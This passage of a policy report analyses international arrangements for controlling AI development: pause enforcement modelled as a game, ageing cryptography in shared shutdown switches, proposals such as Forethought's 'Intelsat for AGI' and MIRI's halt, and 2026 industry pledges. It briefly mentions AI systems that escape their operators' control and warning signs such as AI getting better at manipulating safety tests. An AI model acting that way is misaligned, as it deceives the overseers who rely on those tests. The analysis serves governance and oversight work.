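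Finke also asks how the agreement could end once it has succeeded, a condition that none of the surveyed treaties defines. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it can arrive before AI is safe, and developers can spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, though governments may not accept its judgement. If the limits ended after a period without AI accidents, anyone who wanted to prolong the limits would be tempted to cause an accident. If the limits ended only when a global AI project began, a state whose participation was essential could keep everyone else bound by refusing to join.

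Finke's answer is a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which the members would need to approve. If the members could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could withdraw earlier with four months' notice.

The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to catch up, and wants members to be free to respond before that country finishes building its data centre. If no such country existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Finke therefore sets the notice period by the needs of the member that leaves. The members that stay might need longer, especially if they had dismissed their researchers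 or sold their chips.

The default when members fail to agree also affects their bargaining power. If the limits lapse, the member most eager to resume development can get its way by rejecting every proposal. Under Intelsat's interim agreement, by contrast, the existing terms continued, which favoured the United States. A five-year term with a two-year extension makes joining easier but gives the most impatient member a strong bargaining position in year five.

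A shared system also needs exit terms for its equipment. A state leaving the five-state shutdown switch should lose its power to order shutdowns no later than the day its own data centres disconnect. Otherwise, it could temporarily help shut down the other states' data centres without risking its own.

### How a pause becomes harder to enforce

An agreement can also weaken while everyone obeys it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, a leader in AI and a follower six months behind. Both stop making their AI more capable, but they continue safety research and keep adding chips and data centres, so their compute doubles every six months. In the model, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so a secret research programme begins with twice the research capacity of one started a year earlier.

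If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is longer than its six-month lag because it initially makes 81% of its progress by learning from the leader's work, and it has less left to learn as it catches up. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, only 5.7. The visible gap between the two countries is the same after two years, but the leader then has less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

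Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats undetected gets 3.2. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. Suppose monitoring would uncover a secret programme *m* times a month on average, and the other country has *w* months in which a discovery is still useful. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), and cheating does not pay if

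3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5

This holds when the chance of discovery is at least 32%, which requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Halving the time to respond, *w*, therefore doubles the monitoring needed, *m*. With 12 months to respond, *m* must be at least 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months on average. With 5.7 months, it must be at least 0.067, or one every 15 months.

Cooperation gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than racing does, but monitoring reduces that payoff by 27 × *m*. Neither country will therefore accept an *m* above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056.

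| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed to deter cheating | Each country's gain after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | −0.30 |

The net gain from cooperation disappears at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but the burden of monitoring would exceed the benefits of cooperation.

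Gan finds two ways to postpone this date. In the first, both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it. In a separate simulation, this cuts the chance of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game's risk makes cooperation more attractive, so it remains possible until month 25.5.

The second is to halve the cost of monitoring, which makes cooperation possible until month 31.8. The game no longer applies after that because the example's 36-month pause would end before a cheat could catch up, not because monitoring becomes too expensive.

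These dates are not forecasts. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes the growth rate of compute. The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative, and Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values placed on survival and strategic control. Small changes to these inputs can shift the dates substantially.

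| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in an open race | 10.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

The result also depends on how Gan defines losing, which treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. But in the example, a leader that discovered nothing and restarted on schedule would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If governments cared only about that final milestone, a secret advance by the follower would not be decisive, and this reason for the deadline would disappear.

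The assumed danger of AI also affects when cooperation is possible. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. The scenario behind the catch-up times assumes an 80% chance, which is high enough that the leader would rather stay paused than restart and join the race. The leader's threat to respond becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

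Even when monitoring deters cheating, it gives poor protection if somebody cheats anyway. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret advance still has a 68% chance of success. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would require an *m* of 0.19, more than three times the level either country would accept. Governments may well want more assurance than the model's perfectly rational players do. Gan's model also leaves out false alarms and the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets. Both omissions make cooperation look easier than it would be.

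The argument that time runs short is more convincing than any of the dates, because it assumes only that compute keeps growing and that a pause does not limit that growth. An agreement that also froze the number of chips would remove the cause, at least in the model. New START similarly limited spare launchers as well as deployed weapons. But countries use the same chips for ordinary business, so a freeze would cost them far more than a limit on empty silos.

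Gan suggests making inspections stricter over time or restarting development earlier. The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a five-year US–China pause, which would run past every date in the example. Plan A would need at least one of Gan's changes, or much cheaper monitoring.

### When the cryptography ages

Codes and signatures also weaken with age, as people and now AI systems find better ways to attack them. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed.

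The companies did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. According to the statement, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years later.

American agencies had already reacted. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, urged the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the change, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies supported a faster change for everyone. The public cannot judge how urgent the problem is because the evidence is secret.

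The danger depends on what the cryptography protects. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries already store encrypted information to decrypt it later. If someone copies an encrypted inspection report today, a new algorithm next year will not protect that copy. A forged shutdown order, by contrast, is dangerous only if the switch still accepts the old kind of signature when somebody learns to forge it, so the switch's members can prevent the danger by changing to a new kind in time. The same applies to threshold signatures.

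Members of a shared system must coordinate any change to the algorithm they use for signatures. Suppose the five states sign shutdown orders with an ageing algorithm. If one state starts using a new one, the others' data centres will reject its orders until they have software that can check them. If another state stops accepting old signatures early, its data centres will reject genuine orders from members still using them. The members have to install software that can check both old and new signatures, create and exchange new keys, start signing with them, and only then stop accepting the old signatures.

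Until the last step, a forger can still attack any data centre that accepts an old signature alone. The whole system is therefore not safe until the slowest member completes that step. The members could require both signatures on every order during the changeover, so a forger would have to break both algorithms. But a fault in either algorithm could then block a genuine order.

Even organisations in one country are changing at different speeds. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new equipment for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, while federal agencies have until 2030 and Google aims for 2029. The NSA's guidance starts with listing where each algorithm is used and deciding what to do about equipment that nobody can update. If the members of a joint switch had built an algorithm permanently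 into their chips, they might have to replace them. ICANN's latest change of the root key took years even though it kept the same algorithm.

The United States government learned about the new weaknesses before the public did, and nobody has published the proof. If the government asked a rival such as China to replace an algorithm in a shared switch, China would have to rely largely on the Americans' word that the old one was unsafe, and might suspect that they could break the replacement. Documents leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had done something similar, by putting a back door into a standard for generating random numbers.

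The replacement standards may also have unintended flaws. Otto reports that Anthropic separately found a method that weakens the mathematics behind two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The method does not break either standard in practice, but the company is "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Designing a system whose algorithms can be changed again is therefore safer than searching for an algorithm that will last forever.

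Before anyone knows which algorithm will fail, the members should decide who can declare one unsafe. If all five states have to agree, a state that has secretly learned to exploit a flaw can block the repair. If any one state can force a change, it can impose repeated costs on the others or push them towards an algorithm it knows how to break. The members could let any state start preparing for a change but require three of the five to agree before the old algorithm is retired. They could also choose replacements in advance, through open review, that are based on different kinds of mathematics, so that one discovery would be less likely to break them all.

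They also need a deadline and a rule for members that miss it. Disconnecting a late member protects the others from forged orders but leaves its data centres outside the switch. If that member hosts two thirds of the data centres, it may be better to pay for its new equipment. The members should also sign their archives again with the new algorithm before people can forge the old signatures. Otherwise, a government could forge an inspection record and backdate it by years.

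The hardest case is a signature algorithm that fails without warning. Members normally introduce a new key by signing it with the old one, as ICANN does. If an attacker can forge the old key's signatures, they can introduce a key too, and the data centres cannot tell which is genuine. The members can prepare for this by creating a spare key that uses a different algorithm at the start and installing the means to check its signatures in every data centre. They would then keep the spare key offline and use it only to approve a replacement.

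## Proposals for shared control of powerful AI

The five-state switch is an invented example, but several research groups have published detailed plans for putting real AI development under shared control. They disagree about whether governments should build powerful AI together or stop anyone from building it, and about which governments should decide.

### Four designs

Forethought, a research organisation, wants a group of democracies to build AI as joint owners. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an organisation called "Intelsat for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan,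 South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. They would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the AI. Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10^27 operations outside it. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose nearly the opposite in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, until researchers can reliably control superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Forethought's limit, and require approval and monitoring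 for runs above 10^22. It would also restrict research into better algorithms.

Nobody could keep more than about 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen such chips would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and about five years to reach the upper one, by the earlier compute formula. Anyone trying to cheat would therefore have to combine many small sites or find an algorithm that needed much less compute.

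MIRI's plan requires both the United States and China to take part because a pause by one would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the pause might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

The third plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, came out in July 2026 and includes a restart. In its scenario, Plan A, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, governments trace AI chips and move them to licensed data centres, which the other side audits. Axios' *First look* (2026) calls what follows a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI gradually. Gan's model, described earlier, suggests that such a deal would become harder to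 enforce as the pause went on.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, an Oxford memo by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), proposes a partnership of "bridge powers" that would exclude both leading powers. (This Abecassis is not the one at MIRI.) Bridge powers are countries with considerable AI talent and equipment but too little to keep up alone. They can rely on foreign models and risk losing access, or avoid those models and fall behind. The memo appeared seven months before the American order that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers.

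This partnership probably could not catch up. By the memo's figures, the United States had 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computing cluster for it $20.6 billion. They hope the partners can compensate by using more efficient methods and attracting researchers home, and they note that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes researchers who grew up in Europe and now work in California. The partners would also still buy American chips, so the United States could slow them down by refusing to sell.

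| Design | Who would decide | Authority over members | Authority over others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Nine founders and later investors, with votes based on equity | Approves large training runs and owns the jointly built models | Can cut states off from AI-related trade |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, at least at first | Limits training, chips and research | Sanctions, export controls and, if those fail, disruption of AI projects |
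| AI Futures Project | Mainly the United States and China | Pauses development, then licenses and audits it | Seeks a deal among all major powers |
| Abecassis and colleagues | The founders, under rules they would choose | Manages pooled chips, money and data | None |

The Oxford partnership would have the least authority, so it would be the easiest to trust, but it would not restrain the two countries most likely to build superintelligence. MIRI's proposed halt would restrain everyone, including states that never agreed to it.

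### Who could pass and block decisions

In Forethought's design, countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for all countries "in good standing", which roughly means that they do not train large models without permission and do not attack members. Governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries could vote.

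Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

If every share carries a vote, the United States has 52% of the votes and needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach the two thirds required for a major decision. The other eight founders have 15 points between them, which would bring the total to 67%. If one founder with an average share of 1.9 points objected, the United States would need support from outside the founding group. All the other countries combined have 48%, so they could pass nothing without the United States.

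The founder test protects the smaller founders much better than their votes do. Any four of them could block a major decision, even if they had only 7.5% of the votes. New Zealand would count as much as the United States in this test, although it would get only about 0.2% of the equity if the eight split their 15% in proportion to the size of their economies. That would be too little for a board seat, which requires more than 1% of the investment.

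However, the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits the founder test. This may be an oversight, since the appendix is supposed to spell out the same plan, but the omission would change who is in control. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23% and their shares weren't counted in votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to make every major decision alone. Its share would be even larger at the start, when the founders might be the only voters.

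| Decision | Votes and consent needed to pass it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The American votes | The United States |
| Major, with the founder test | The American votes, 14.7 more points and five other founders | The United States, any four other founders, or others with over a third of the votes |
| Major, draft treaty, every share votes | The American votes and 14.7 more points | The United States, or others with over a third of the votes |
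| Major, draft treaty, private buyers own 23% and their shares do not count | The American votes | The United States |

Forethought gives the United States a majority because it thinks the plan would otherwise be politically impossible. In return for accepting some limits, the United States would get money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. Its partners could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips, or to sell them to China. Forethought admits that such threats are very unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close. This is plausible, though the same belief would give the United States a stronger reason to keep AGI for itself.

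The arrangement would be temporary, like Intelsat's first agreement. The members would settle permanent terms within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But unlike Intelsat's European members, the partners might face a United States whose lead was growing, and they would be renegotiating when they had the least to offer.

### Shutdown switches for nine governments

Forethought would put half of the project's data centres in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The main purpose is to stop the United States from taking them over once the project has built AGI.

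The plan does not specify how many founders would have to agree to a shutdown. If any one could order it, and each independently had a 2% chance per year of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be

1 − 0.98^9 = 0.166

or about 17% a year. Over ten years it would be 84%. A founder could also threaten a shutdown to win a contract or a larger share of the profits.

Requiring two founders would reduce the yearly risk to 1.3%, and requiring three would reduce it to 0.06%. If each founder had a 10% chance of failing to respond in an emergency, as in the earlier example, wrongful blocking would still be extremely unlikely under either rule. The greater danger is that the United States would pressure all its partners at once. Several of them host American troops or rely on American intelligence. With a threshold of three, the United States would have to win over or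 intimidate six of the other eight founders to prevent a shutdown, so a threshold of two or three is probably better than one.

The location of the data centres is a problem under any threshold. The other founders could shut down those on their own territory by cutting the power. They need a special switch for the half in the United States, but the United States could physically prevent a shutdown, as the main host could in the five-state example. Chips that need regularly renewed licences would be harder to bypass, but would make an accidental halt more likely. If the United States had already copied the model, it could also run the copy on other chips. The Oxford memo estimates that the United States controls about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity.

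### Splitting a model's weights

Forethought also wants to encrypt the model weights, "if technically feasible", and divide them among the nine founders so that six would have to agree to decrypt them. The simplest way to do something similar would be to encrypt the weights with a short key and split the key among the founders by secret sharing. It would then not matter much who held the encrypted file.

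Under this rule, six founders could decrypt the weights without the United States, even though the voting rules require its consent to release them. The designers could fix this by also requiring an American share, but the United States could then prevent any decryption by refusing to take part.

A more serious difficulty is that an AI model cannot run while its weights are under ordinary encryption, because the chips have to do arithmetic with the weights. ICANN uses the internet's root key only a few times a year, but a widely used AI model runs continuously on thousands of chips, and each group of chips running it needs a complete copy of the weights.

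Splitting the key therefore protects stored weights much better than weights in use. It would be valuable for backups, or for a finished model the members had decided not to deploy, but it would do little to stop the host of a working data centre from copying the weights out of the chips' memory. Nobody can take back a copy, and changing or refreshing the founders' key shares afterwards affects only the files still encrypted.

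Confidential computing, which uses the protected areas inside chips described earlier, can make the weights harder to copy because the chips decrypt them only inside such an area. Before the founders release the decryption key, the hardware proves which software it is running by signing a message with a secret that the manufacturer built in. The founders could withhold the key from a machine running software they had not approved.

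This probably protects well against a dishonest employee or an ordinary hacker, but less well against a government that controls the building and can take measurements from the chips for as long as it likes. If Nvidia made the chips, the other founders would also be relying on an American company to protect them from the American government.

In principle, several computers could run a model together while each held only a share of its weights, much as the holders of a threshold signature key can sign without assembling the key. Current methods are far too slow and send too much data between the computers to run a leading AI model at scale.

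Dispersed data centres stop one host from seizing all the project's computing power, but if every site runs the model, every site has a complete copy that could be stolen. The members could instead give each country only some of the model's layers, so that no host had them all. Text would then appear slowly, because generating each word would require a trip through every country. If one trip around three continents took 0.3 seconds, the model would produce about three words a second. Abecassis and colleagues point to a French–British project on training AI across borders, but expect data centres with many chips in one place to keep some performance advantage.

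None of these measures divides the knowledge of how to build the model. If an American company did most of the work, its staff could probably train a similar model after a split, and the United States would have the chips to do it.

### Objections to a joint project

A joint AGI project could concentrate more power than any existing company or government has. Forethought accepts this risk partly because a monopoly would give the developer time to slow down at dangerous moments. It argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than one country, since each member fears the others and will demand checks. The draft treaty also calls for rules to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. This answer to the risk depends on the other founders having real power. If the project lacked the founder test and the United States could disconnect the switches,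 it would resemble an American national programme with foreign funding.

Shared control may also slow decisions, as it has at ITER. Forethought's proposal addresses this mainly by letting the United States make ordinary decisions alone, which gives up some of the protection against concentrated power. Abecassis and colleagues would give the partnership's managers considerable independence under the oversight of member states. This might work for hiring staff and buying chips, but deciding whether to deploy a dangerous model should probably take longer.

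More members also mean more people who could leak the weights. Forethought acknowledges that this is a disadvantage compared with an American government project, but thinks governments could protect an international project better than private companies protect theirs. Five of the founders already have arrangements for sharing secrets, which helps, but this would not be enough to meet the draft treaty's requirement that the models be secure against theft even in a state-level cyberattack.

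The founders have less than a tenth of the world's population, and Forethought itself calls this "unrepresentative and unjust". Other countries would receive a share of the profits, limited access to models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Each person's share of the profits might be small. If the project distributed $1 trillion in a year and every country qualified, the 5% that Forethought would divide by population would come to about $6 per person. Nobody could enforce the promise once the founders had AGI, which is the usual problem with commitments by rising powers.

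China could join and buy equity, but as a non-founder it would have no shutdown switch or share of the weights. If it refused to join and trained its own large models, members would cut it off from AI-related trade. China might reasonably see the project as a way to lock in American dominance, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Forethought recognises that leaving China out could lead to a race or a war. A UN project would be more legitimate, but Forethought thinks it would be less feasible and could stall in the Security Council.

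Scher and colleagues raise the most fundamental objection. Votes and split keys control an AI system only if it does what its operators want. They argue that nobody knows how to ensure this for a superintelligence, so governments that built one together would face the same danger as a company that built one alone. Forethought replies that a project well ahead of its rivals could pause for months to deal with problems. But the project would gain that lead by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which Forethought admits would bring AGI sooner.

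Forethought's plan would make sense if researchers need only a few extra months to solve the control problem, but it would hasten a disaster if they need decades. Nobody knows which is true, so funding the larger training runs would be reckless until the members have shown that they can stop one.

The two plans led by the United States and China avoid joint ownership but need much more inspection. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the parties to Plan A would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. The plan aims to cover about 99% of the world's AI compute, but according to its own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. Even if it met this target, the remaining 1% could amount to about 200,000 of the 20.2 million leading chips that Epoch AI counts. If these chips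 were as fast as H100s and somebody gathered them together, they could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in a month, or 200 times MIRI's limit for a training run.

### The case for separate development

Forethought only tentatively prefers a joint project to well-regulated private companies. Several competing companies are likely to innovate more, and none can easily dominate the others or the government that regulates them. Customers can change suppliers, and a dangerous flaw in one company's model need not affect the rest. But with competition, a company that stops to fix a problem may lose its lead.

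A national project would be simpler to run than an international one because it would have one legal system and fewer people with access to the weights. This is a good argument for a national project in the United States, but a poor one in most other countries. Abecassis and colleagues think separate national efforts by the bridge powers would duplicate expensive infrastructure and still fall behind.

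Separate developers could also accept common limits without sharing their models. This requires less trust than a joint project because nobody has to hand over weights or give a foreign government a switch, but it requires more checking because developers can't see each other's work.

### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

Companies and governments have so far moved towards developing AI separately under some common rules, and their commitments are much weaker than any of the halts or joint projects described above would require.

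Companies can easily abandon voluntary limits. In July, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their systems became too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day. Willison (2026) later counted 1,324, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development",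 but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Within hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said "the details need working through", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

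The CEOs of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development but gave few details. Anthropic promised to take only one step regardless of what its competitors did, which was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators access too. Neither company committed to a particular speed of development.

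Rival companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law. Amodei wants the US government to grant a waiver, but Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that the companies have nobody in Europe to ask for one.

Critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeal was a bid to shape regulation in their favour. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objected to letting the industry police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The companies' interest in keeping their lead is a good reason for governments to set the limits, but it does not show that limits are unnecessary.

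Amodei acknowledged that democracies could slow down only by the length of their lead over China. If MIRI's 2025 estimate is still about right, that lead is roughly six months. Anthropic's policy chief also called for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. A ban might lengthen the lead but would make it harder to persuade China that the slowdown was meant to protect everyone.

Outside evaluators have already faced the trade-off between transparency and security. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. It let METR disclose the removal. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence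 they can't see, much as inspectors using an information barrier trust a green light without seeing the measurements behind it.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, which would reduce the need to trust any one of them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that the evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of AI research done by AI. They would not have the power to stop a training run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation.

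In December, companies were still discussing how to define a limit. Pachocki had proposed that each company adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it was better at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in response but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could respect the limit and still make its models much more capable. A company could also drop the limit later, since each would adopt it individually.

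Governments have agreed on less than these proposals call for. In mid-September, AI was at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi because of worries about catastrophic risks, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But in Shenzhen in November, they and President Putin promised a dialogue about nuclear risks.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries start with warning signs instead of a general limit on the pace of AI development. They would agree in advance to slow or stop certain steps if warning signs appeared, such as AI doing much more AI research on its own or getting better at manipulating safety tests. Wagman, who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, wants cheating to be detectable and to carry consequences serious enough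 that neither side needs to trust the other. This is more realistic than joint ownership between rivals. But many of the warning signs would appear first inside companies, and if Anthropic will not publish such evidence for fear of helping competitors, the American government is unlikely to show it to China.

Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, back the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November. They promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Shared warnings could still be useful, because companies that learn of an incident quickly can check their own systems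 for the same fault.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). If the framework relied on the Security Council to enforce limits on AI, the United States and China could each veto any action against themselves. The veto also stalled the Baruch Plan.
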